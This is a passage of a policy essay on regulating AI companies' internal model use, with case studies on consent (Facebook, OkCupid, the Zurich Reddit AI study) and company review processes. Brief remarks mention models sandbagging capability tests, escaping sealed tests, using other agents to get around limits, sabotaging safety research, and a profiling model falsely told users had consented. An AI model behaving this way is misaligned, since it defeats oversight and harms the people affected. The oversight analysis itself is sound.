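The analogy is helpful but limited. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is both large and plainly scientific, and that a finding about how models learn may end up in next year's product. The article's wording may also leave a loophole. It exempts "AI systems or AI models", so a company might build a special research system around an ordinary general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system.

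Article 2(8) is simpler because it concerns work done on a model, not work done by one. The exclusion ends once the developer puts the model to use. It is unclear which activities before that point are exempt, which matters for models that can act while still in training.

Kwon and Casper also read the Act as covering most internal deployment, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support. The reading is plausible, at least for agents doing everyday work in Europe, but a company's lawyers could argue for a much narrower one.

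### "Extensively" in US state law

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly mention internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which triggers the public transparency reports. But a large developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally".

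Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper note in their analysis of the laws as of January 2026. The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its work. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents would be extensive by any of these measures. But if five researchers let a new model manage training runs for a week, the trial would be small in headcount and duration, yet among the most serious internal uses because of the model's access.

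Until a regulator or court settles what "extensive" use means, each developer decides for itself, much as each university decides what "generalizable knowledge" means. The university at least has an IRB with an outside member, and a federal office oversees it. A developer that decides its use is not yet extensive doesn't have to ask anyone, and outsiders may never learn of the decision.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over materials on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves "the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful model internally for years and breach its duty to cooperate without anyone detecting it, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

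### Five triggers and three hard cases

Lawmakers could base a trigger on the purpose of an activity, on release, on a model's capability, on the access it has, or on the computing power that went into it. Some internal uses are much harder to classify than others:

- A model writes production code, the software that the company's products and systems actually run on.
- Testers evaluate a model with its safeguards lowered, to see what it could do if it did not refuse.
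- A model still in training practices its tasks with real tools, such as a browser or a command line.

The results in this table are inferences from how each trigger works, since nobody seems to have tried all five on cases like these.

| Trigger | Writing production code | Evaluation with safeguards lowered | Training with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, with research and testing exempt | Review | Exempt | Exempt |
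| Release to outsiders | No review | No review | No review |
| Capability above a set level | Review, if earlier tests measured it well | Unknown until the evaluation is finished | Uncertain, because training keeps changing the model |
| Access to important systems | Review | Review, unless testers have sealed the model off | Review, if the tools reach important systems |
| Training compute above a set amount | Review, even for trivial uses | Review, even in a sealed environment | Review once the run passes the amount |

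Requiring review when a model is released is the easiest rule for an outsider to check, but it misses all three cases. Basing review on the purpose of the activity works better for production code, but it exempts the evaluation and the training run, even though the danger comes from what the model can reach. A model that breaks out of a badly sealed test can do the same damage as one that breaks out of ordinary work.

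A capability threshold comes closest to what people are worried about. But a company has to run a dangerous-capability evaluation to learn whether a model is above the threshold, so a rule that applies only above it can't govern that evaluation. A model that deliberately underperforms would also test below the threshold. Developers can partly address these problems by assuming that a new model is at least as capable as the last one until tests show otherwise.

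A trigger based on training compute leaves much less to argue about than one based on use, because a developer plans a large training run in advance and can document how much computing it used. Kwon and Casper also suggest limits on the total computing power used to run a model, which would be harder to game than descriptions of its use. They acknowledge that such thresholds may not track risk. A model's training compute is the same whether it answers questions in isolation or has access to the company's servers, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it.

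Those two situations differ in what the system can access. Kwon and Casper discuss similar functional criteria: whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. A rule could list the permissions that trigger review, such as changing production code, starting training runs, reaching the open internet or altering the monitoring software. Nobody would then have to decide whether the activity was really research.

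However, regulators can't easily see permissions from outside, so an access trigger depends on what the company reports. The rule would also have to count everything a model can cause other systems to do, because an agent that can't start a training run may be able to get another agent to start one. And nearly every useful agent has some access, so a broad list would recreate the problem of the rotating headlines.

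The most workable arrangement may be to use two triggers. Compute would determine which models a developer has to declare, even if it never intends to release them. US rules on dangerous pathogens similarly apply to possession, whatever the purpose. Access would then determine when a declared model needs a new review. A company could still understate a model's permissions, but the regulator would already know about the model.

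### When the system changes every week

Any of these triggers can work at the time of the review but fail a month later if the model has changed. IRBs approve a written plan, and the Common Rule has an expedited procedure for minor changes to approved research. This is manageable when a study changes a few times a year, but an internal model may get new training data and a new tool in the same week.

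Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it has not had to make a new disclosure. The California and New York laws let developers define in their own safety frameworks when a modification is substantial. Both laws also require quarterly summaries, but these can be three months out of date.

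Whether an update triggers review can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a company promises a new review whenever an update raises a model's score on a capability test by more than 5%, and each weekly update raises it by 2%. If the company compares each version with the one before it, no update triggers a review, even though the score rises by about 27% in twelve weeks (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27). If it instead compares each version with the last one it reviewed, the third update triggers a review, because the score has by then risen by about 6% (1.02³ ≈ 1.06).

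The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models handles change better, at least on paper. It ties new assessments to events, such as a model gaining access to more tools or using more computing power when it runs. But the duty to reassess begins when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds, so the developer still makes the judgment. The developer could consider each new tool separately and never what the tools make possible together.

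A reviewed internal model can also become a dozen variants, each with different training and permissions, and someone has to decide whether the original approval covers them all. A sensible default would be that it covers a variant only while the variant stays within the limits the reviewers approved, and that gaining a new permission from the list always ends that coverage. The company would still need baselines for tracking how gradual changes in ability add up.

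None of this is possible unless the company records the changes. Kwon and Casper suggest continuous logs of modifications, evaluations and incidents that an auditor could inspect. They warn that more intensive oversight takes more work and that auditors would need the expertise to interpret what they found. Logs would let an investigator establish which version of a model was running, and with what permissions, when something went wrong, though they wouldn't be enough to determine which combinations of small changes are dangerous.

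## Consent and the people exposed

A trigger determines which activities someone must review, but not whether the people affected have a say. In research ethics, they have a say through informed consent. Online companies have mostly relied on weaker arrangements, sometimes also called informed consent.

Suppose a social network wants to hide some of your friends' posts for a week to see how you react. To get informed consent, it would tell you beforehand what it planned to do and what might go wrong, and it would leave your feed alone unless you agreed. If it offers only a right to opt out, it hides the posts until you find the setting and object. If it only gives notice, it tells you about the test but gives you no choice. If it relies on its terms of service, it points to a box you ticked when you joined, perhaps years before anyone thought of the test. People who do nothing stay out of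 the study under informed consent but are included under the other three arrangements.

Even regulated research sometimes goes ahead without consent. In 2010 James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego, asked his university's institutional review board to approve an experiment on whether Facebook could get more people to vote. The experiment eventually covered 61 million people. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) recounts his arguments for waiving consent: the risk was minimal, users had already granted Facebook the right to run such studies, asking so many people would be extremely costly, and asking might change how they behaved. The board agreed. The paper finds only the last argument reasonable, and responds to the one about cost by pointing out that websites get people to accept cookies with one click.

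The cookie comparison isn't very reassuring, since many people click only to make the banner go away. The paper's better objection is that Fowler's application named loss of confidentiality as the primary concern. That is a risk to Facebook users, but a change in who wins an election affects everyone, including people who have never used Facebook.

### The Facebook emotion study

Facebook's emotion study relied on the terms of service for consent. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. The experiment ran from January 11 to 18, 2012, on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English.

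Facebook withheld some of friends' positive posts from some people's News Feeds, and some of friends' negative posts from other people's. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each post of the kind being withheld had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out each time the person viewed the feed, depending on their user ID. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

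People in the control groups also had posts left out of their feeds, but at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so the right comparison for someone who missed 10% of the positive posts was someone who missed 4.68% of all posts. Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in about three million posts that the participants wrote that week.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words written | Change in negative words written |
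|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

A fall of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. The d in the table is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest effects here were a tenth of that. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the effects were small, arguing that even d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The effect on how much people wrote was larger, as those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words.

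It is hard to tell from this result whether the study hurt anyone. Kramer and colleagues measured words, which are an imperfect guide to mood. An average effect this small could mean no harm at all, or a bad week for a few people who were already struggling, and the study's design had no way to identify those people.

The paper said the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree, "constituting informed consent for this research". But users had only accepted terms, and those terms did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Participants had no chance to refuse, and most could have learned of the study only from the news two years later, without finding out whether they had been in it.

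According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics of Facebook's experiment objected mainly to the lack of any consent beyond the terms of service and of meaningful outside review. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the experiment's researchers received hundreds of concerned emails, and that Facebook and the lead author apologized. It also reports that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

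The journal's editor-in-chief published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) called informed consent and a chance to opt out best practice in most instances, and worried that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with those principles. But Verma accepted that the Common Rule didn't bind Facebook, and stood by the decision to publish. The authors had told the journal that Facebook ran the experiment "for internal purposes".

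Asking participants to consent to this specific experiment would probably have ruined it, because people write differently when they know someone is watching their mood. Facebook could instead have asked for volunteers for occasional tests of the feed, without saying what each test was about. Volunteers might differ from other users, so the results would generalize less well, but that is a modest drawback for a finding this small.

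### OkCupid's false match scores

A month after the Facebook story broke, the dating site OkCupid announced that it experimented on its users too. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the site's blog, co-founder Rudder (2014) told users that anyone on the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. OkCupid had once removed every photo from the site for seven hours. It had also hidden the text of some profiles, and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of each other.

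The test that caused trouble concerned the match percentage, the site's prediction of how well two people would get on. Rudder wanted to know whether the percentage worked only because people believed it, so OkCupid showed a score of 90% to pairs whose true score was 30%. These people sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, the site's measure of a real conversation. OkCupid then did the reverse, telling good matches they were bad.

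Facebook had withheld true posts, whereas OkCupid made false statements about what its users had come for. It's hard to see how a general clause about testing could cover that. But OkCupid told people afterward. In *It's Not OK Cupid*, an interview with Zwillich, Rudder said that every user who had sent a message under a false score received the correct one.

Researchers call this debriefing, and *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends it for studies where telling people in advance might distort the result. Debriefing corrects a false belief, but it comes too late to let anyone choose whether to take part, and it can miss the people who most need it. If OkCupid notified only those who had sent a message, as Rudder's wording suggests, someone who saw a false 30% match score and never wrote to a promising match would not have learned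 that the score was false.

### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

Michelle Meyer attributes much of this outrage to the "A/B illusion", since people also don't consent when a company imposes a single version on everyone.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read a short story about someone making a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed it on every doctor's badge, others that the director displayed it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35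 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

The same pattern appeared in six of seven areas outside hospital care, including self-driving cars and retirement plans. The exception was basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. None of the stories mentioned consent, but in the four studies where the team analyzed written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people involved, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone.

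Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion from six studies. When participants found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they objected to the experiment, but less strongly than to the policy.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, ask readers to imagine a restaurant that serves dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but assigning desserts at random is objectionable to 60%. None of them has anything against randomness. So there are two possible tests of whether people dislike an experiment, where r is one person's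 rating:

- A/B effect: r(experiment) < [r(A) + r(B)] / 2
- Experiment aversion: r(experiment) < min[r(A), r(B)]

Someone who gives policy A a 5, policy B a 2 and the experiment a 2 meets the first condition, since 2 is below the policies' average of 3.5. They don't meet the second, because they rate the experiment as highly as the policy they like least. Meyer and colleagues had shown only the A/B effect. Each of their participants rated a single option, so nobody could check the second, stricter condition directly. Dietvorst and colleagues approximated that check for seven of the nine scenarios by pairing ratings from different people. The experiments then averaged 3.48 and the worse policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

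They also thought the hospital story was unfair because only readers of the experimental version learned that the director had two safety measures available and was withholding one from each patient.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by having 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In every scenario but self-driving cars, four of the five, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert argument can't explain. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

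Later replications haven't settled the argument over experiment aversion. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, presented work with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis that covered more countries and varied the wording. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that only one of their seven studies, an exact copy of an original study, found the aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of their measures did show aversion. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both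 policies, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Respondents minded experiments least when they compared new COVID-19 drugs or vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume that the experts already knew the answer.

These surveys all ask about imaginary decisions. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a real German program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked which way of running it was morally best, 39% of participants chose a randomized experiment. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 actual households, 72% chose the experiment. Chlond and colleagues conclude that moral objections are a weaker barrier than the surveys suggest, which seems right. But the participants were choosing for other people, and some stood to earn money from what the experiment revealed, so their choices don't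 show that the households would have agreed.

Taken together, the studies indicate that a sizeable minority of people dislike experiments as such, at least in medical settings, but not that most do. Almost everyone dislikes experiments that contain something they would also dislike outside an experiment. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, argues that people would have objected even more if Facebook had put sad stories in every user's feed without an experiment.

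Neither side disputes that people ask about consent mainly when they hear the word "experiment", so public complaints are a poor guide to where consent is missing. When an AI company gives an agent access to its customers' records, it is adopting a policy. Hardly anyone will call this an experiment on the customers, although its effects may be less certain than those of an A/B test.

The reaction may also have taught companies to keep quiet about their experiments. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, pointed out that Facebook was criticized for a study it published, but much less for the commercial studies it kept private, which probably carried more risk and less social benefit. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision makers who expect objections may run their experiments in secret or skip them. Skipping them is also a problem, Meyer told Nautilus, because it leaves decisions to the intuitions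 of whoever is in charge.

The evidence for this chilling effect is thin. Simonsohn says that several companies stopped working with academics after the Facebook story, but nobody seems to have counted the studies that companies didn't publish. Platforms kept experimenting, so if the outrage reduced anything, it was probably publication. AI companies have a similar incentive to stay quiet, since a company that describes a worrying internal incident draws press coverage that a silent competitor avoids.

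### When the people harmed aren't the users

On October 19, 2017, Facebook began showing only friends' posts and paid content in the main News Feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Unpaid posts from news outlets, charities, businesses and political parties went to a separate page called Explore, even if the user followed them. Nieman Lab noted that publishers could get back into the main feed by buying ads.

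Engagement with these pages fell by between 60% and 80%, according to a Guardian report summarized in Silicon Republic's *Facebook clarifies News Feed experiment for online publishers* (2017). Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017) described the damage to Cambodian organizations that depended on Facebook to reach people. A Cambodian freelancer quoted in Tobitt's *Facebook ends experiment to take news out of users’ News Feed* accused the company of playing a "dangerous game".

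The test came at an especially bad time for Serbia. According to the Center for International Media Assistance, the government dominated traditional media there, so almost all independent outlets had moved online. The number of registered online outlets had grown from 35 in 2014 to 146 in 2016. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said that adopting the change worldwide would be disastrous for the survival of many outlets.

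Facebook ended the test on March 1, 2018. According to Fortune (2018), the reasons Facebook gave concerned only users, who were less satisfied with what they saw and no better connected to friends and family. Frenkel (2018), in *Facebook to End News Feed Experiment in 6 Countries*, adds that Facebook acknowledged it could have communicated better with publishers but did not accept that the test had contributed to a rise in misinformation.

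Even if every user in all six countries had given fully informed consent, publishers would have lost just as many readers. Users could accept risks to themselves, but they could not consent on the publishers' behalf. The publishers had accounts and had agreed to Facebook's terms, but Facebook was studying users' reactions, not theirs. If users had liked the new feed, Facebook's stated reasons for ending the test would have been reasons to keep the feed, even though publishers were losing readers.

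Facebook could easily have warned the publishers and asked them about the plan. They were identifiable organizations with a lot at stake, and telling them about the test would not have spoiled a comparison of what readers preferred. Facebook could also have tried the change on a small share of users in each country, so that no publisher lost most of its audience at once.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

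Researchers at the University of Zurich had a better reason for not asking for consent first, but they faced more serious consequences. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. They posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, breaking the forum's rules. In some comments, the AI posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first estimated the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history to personalize the argument.

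The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary because people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently. This is plausible, but it is a better reason for hiding the hypothesis than for inventing a sexual assault. They had also instructed the profiling model not to worry about ethics or privacy, falsely telling it that the users had given informed consent.

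An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project beforehand and warned that it would be exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from the arguments they had planned, which appealed to general values, to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

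After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said the committee would be stricter and would coordinate with online communities before such studies. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results, although an early draft had reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. The public had some interest in knowing that, so this is another case where the outcry may have limited what the public learned as well as enforcing a standard.

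Unlike Facebook's users, the members of r/changemyview had moderators who could speak for them. The moderators wrote the rules and knew what members would tolerate. If consulted beforehand, they could have discussed which kinds of deception to rule out while keeping the experiment secret from members, or they could have refused. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without sending anything to its members. That kind of study can't show how real people respond in the moment, but it needs much less from them.

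### Who could consent to an internal model

There seems to be no published scheme for getting consent to a model that a company uses only internally, so what follows is inferred from the platform cases. Such a model can affect the company's employees, the customers whose data it reads, the owners of outside systems it reaches, and the public. Some of these groups are much easier for the company to ask for consent than others.

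**Employees** are the easiest to inform. They know that the model exists, and many of them use it all day. But it is difficult to refuse someone who also decides on promotions, so European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees' consent is freely given. Consent can still protect employees in narrow matters where refusing has few consequences for them, such as whether the company may train the model on their private messages, or whether they will take part in a test of how well it persuades people. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads drew on work logs and Slack messages, and a study like that could leave out anyone who objected without losing much accuracy.

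An employee's consent covers only that employee. An engineer who agrees to work beside a poorly tested agent accepts a risk to their own files and working day, but doesn't accept any risk on behalf of a hospital whose network the agent might reach.

Consent may protect customers better than any other group. The company knows who they are, can contact them before an internal model reads their data, and can exclude the data of anyone who refuses. In a proper request, the company would explain what the model will do with the records and which staff or systems will see the output. A customer who reads a line in the terms about "improving our services" learns almost nothing about an agent that searches a million conversations for business ideas. Customers should also be able to refuse without losing the service.

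The records still include people who never consented. Someone who pastes an email thread into a chatbot can consent for themselves but not for the other people in the thread. A law firm can sign a contract with an AI company, but its clients may never have heard of the model. The AI company would have to remove these people's identifying details or keep the internal model away from such material.

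**Owners of outside systems** can also give real consent if the company plans the contact with their systems. Before security firms attack a client's network to find its weaknesses, they routinely sign an agreement that lists which machines they may touch, when, and whom to call if something breaks. An AI company that wanted to test a model's hacking abilities on a real network could do the same.

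Consent is hard to apply to contact that nobody planned. Hugging Face had no chance to refuse before the hack. Asking for consent beforehand makes no sense, because a company that knew its model was about to break in would stop the model.

Consent can still shape the default rule for what an agent may do. The company could prohibit its agents from logging in to, changing or sending anything to an outside system without the owner's permission, and keep a list of the permissions it has. Reading public web pages would need a looser rule, since their owners have already made them available to anyone. That looser rule wouldn't cover submitting a form on one of those pages, because somebody may act on the submission. An automated screen like Anthropic's could check the list of permissions before each action.

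**The public** can't consent in any useful sense. If the danger is that a model sabotages safety research or plants flaws in widely used software, nearly everybody is at risk, and a company couldn't respect one person's refusal without stopping the work entirely. Political scientists have long handled a mild version of this problem by experimenting on voters without their consent. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces the practice back to Chicago in the 1920s, when an investigator randomly chose which districts would receive encouragement to vote. The paper draws lessons for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. People who live among insects carrying these changes can't opt out either.

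### What could stand in for consent

Notice is the easiest substitute for consent, and it helps when recipients can act on it. A newspaper that had known about the six-country test beforehand could have built up its email list. The owner of a computer system can change passwords and check for damage if the AI company quickly sends a record of what its agent did there. Telling the general public that a company uses a powerful model internally gives individuals almost nothing to act on, although it may help legislators and journalists. OkCupid's messages suggest that the company also has to notify everyone the model may have affected, including people who have no reason to contact it.

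Representation works when a group is too large to ask each member but has common interests. The moderators of r/changemyview were good representatives because the researchers had not chosen them and they answered to the members. For internal models, customers could elect or nominate someone to examine how the company uses their data, and operators of important computer networks could do something similar through their industry bodies. It is much less clear who should speak for the public. A panel appointed by the company has the same independence problem that Carozza and Nossel saw in OpenAI's mental health council. The most obvious representatives of the public are elected governments, which can also enforce a refusal.

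Simonsohn proposes a simpler method, in which companies ask users whether they would accept each version of a product outside an experiment, and drop any version they wouldn't. An AI company could ask website operators whether they would accept an agent that opens accounts, sends messages or probes for security flaws. It would have to ask the people who would bear the consequences, because the refrigerator study suggests that people can be quite willing to approve an experiment on other people's households.

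Liability doesn't require anyone to know the victims in advance. If a company must pay for whatever damage its internal model does to outsiders, it has a reason to consider people it will never meet. But the injured party has to discover that a model was responsible and then prove it, often with records that only the company holds. Liability also works poorly for very small and very large losses. Few people will sue over two dollars, even if a million others lost the same amount, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

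The remaining option is to set limits in advance, which protect people whether or not anyone could have asked for their consent. A company could rule out covert persuasion of outsiders, invented human identities and any unauthorized entry into other people's systems, however valuable the research. These limits would have prevented the worst parts of the Zurich study, and they don't depend on predicting who will get hurt. Researchers will ask for exceptions, because some useful security research needs realistic targets and some studies of persuasion need people who don't know what the study is testing. If the team that wants an exception can also grant it, the limit will do little to protect outsiders, just as the Zurich committee's advice did little to protect the people on Reddit.

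## Internal review boards and who can refuse

On platforms, the person who can refuse a team an exception has nearly always been a colleague, and AI companies have mostly arranged things the same way for their internal models. In internal review, people who work for a company examine another team's plan before it goes ahead. Companies use the term for anything from a word with a senior engineer to a committee that can stop a project. To tell these apart, it helps to know:

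- which plans a team must submit, and who decides whether a given plan is one of them
- who makes the decision
- what criteria they use
- whether a refusal binds, or someone more senior can overrule it

A university's IRB has an unusually firm power to refuse. Under the Common Rule, university officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected and can only try to persuade the board to change its mind. By contrast, Twitter's experiment shepherds and the Zurich ethics committee could only advise.

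### Facebook's research review

Facebook first outlined a review process in October 2014, a few months after the outcry over the emotion study. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, described a fuller version, which Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, also set out in a law review article. It worked like this:

1. All new employees learned the company's rules on data access and privacy. Anyone who did research also attended training on the review program.
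2. An employee who wanted to run a study proposed it to a research lead, an expert in the relevant field with training in research ethics.
3. The lead could quickly approve standard product work, such as testing the color of a button.
4. If the study concerned a particular group of people or a deeply personal topic, the lead sent it to an extended group of five, with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. Leads could send anything else they liked.
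5. The group weighed the benefits, for users or for general knowledge, against risks such as loss of privacy or effects on vulnerable people. It often asked other experts for advice, some of them from outside the company.
6. The study started only when the full group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the team had dealt with the downsides.

On paper, the last step of Facebook's review is stricter than a university IRB's, because one doubtful member of Facebook's group could apparently hold up a study, while an IRB approves studies by majority vote.

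Much more depends on the research lead, who decides whether the five ever see a proposal. Some filter like this is unavoidable. If a platform runs 100,000 experiments a year and refers 1% of them, the group has 1,000 proposals to read, or about four every working day. At 5% it has twenty a day, which is too many to read carefully. University IRBs also filter, and can let one experienced member approve a low-risk study alone.

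The grounds for referral therefore matter a great deal, and Facebook's were based on the subject of a study. The emotion study would probably have qualified because it concerned people's moods, although a team could also have described it as a test of feed ranking. The 2017 test that moved publishers' posts out of the main feed in six countries concerned neither a sensitive topic nor a special group of users. A lead who followed the referral rule literally could have approved it as an ordinary product improvement, if anyone thought of it as research at all. Jackman wrote that the company tended to refer too much rather than too little. That may be true, but it describes the leads' habits, not a rule they had to follow.

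Critics of in-house review object that Facebook's employees were judging Facebook. The complaint is fair, though most members of an IRB also work for the university whose research they review. But an IRB's outside member can vote, while Facebook's outside experts could only advise.

Outsiders also can't easily learn how such a group behaves. Jackman's account has no figures for how many proposals the leads referred or how many the group turned down, so its description could fit a group that refuses one study in ten or one that has never refused any.

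Defenders argue that a research lead who knows the product can approve a button test the same day, and can spot a risk in a ranking change that a committee of outside academics might miss. They also point out that the law required no review for most of these studies, so any serious process was an improvement. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*, the forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, called the published process "a valuable model" for weighing the benefits and risks of new projects. The forum takes funding from technology companies, but the praise seems reasonable for 2016, when few companies had published anything comparable.

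Microsoft is closer to the university system. Its research division has its own federally registered IRB for studies on people, so a company can evidently run one. But registering a board doesn't by itself mean the board reviews ordinary product tests, which make up most of what a platform does to its users.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since automated much of another kind of review, its product risk assessments, which consider whether a new feature could invade privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, along with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still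 handle novel and complex ones. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automated checks replaced manual ones.

These assessments show what a company does with human reviewers once it has a cheaper option. They are not the research review that Jackman described, so we can't tell from them what happened to the five-person group.

NPR's figure and Meta's answer are compatible, since perhaps 90% of product changes are low-risk. But a questionnaire leaves the team that wants to launch largely in charge of judging how risky its change is, and a team that doesn't notice a new kind of risk won't mention it on the form. An often overlooked advantage of automation is that software applies the same rule every time and can record every decision. A company could then have people recheck a random sample of the approvals. If one approval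 in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The same check would suit an AI company whose software screens agents' actions, as Anthropic's does. Such a company has another reason to include people in the sample, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews.

### Who approves internal use at AI companies

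AI companies publish more about their review bodies than platforms did. But they wrote most of the rules for these bodies with public release in mind, and the rules often treat internal use as an extension or an exception.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reviews whether safeguards are good enough and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which governs these reviews, has two capability levels. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release. Only models at the Critical level also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, finds that High ability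 in hacking probably also triggers safeguards for large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws, and kept its older framework as the foundation. The new document applies to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't specify who approves it.

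These rules are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first model at the Critical level, a rating based on its hacking ability. By then OpenAI was already rewriting its framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. That would move review ahead of any deployment, but the company was still working on the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

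Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, hear about the decision afterwards.

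The one important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic wants to justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar risks, so its own add little. A second approval makes sense here because any company in a race can make that argument for every model.

The policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks, from misalignment or from automated research, significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, and the next risk report must discuss how the company decided to deploy such models in the meantime. The officer must also approve "relevant" deployment decisions, which may provide a real check beforehand,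 but the public account can come after the model has been in use for weeks.

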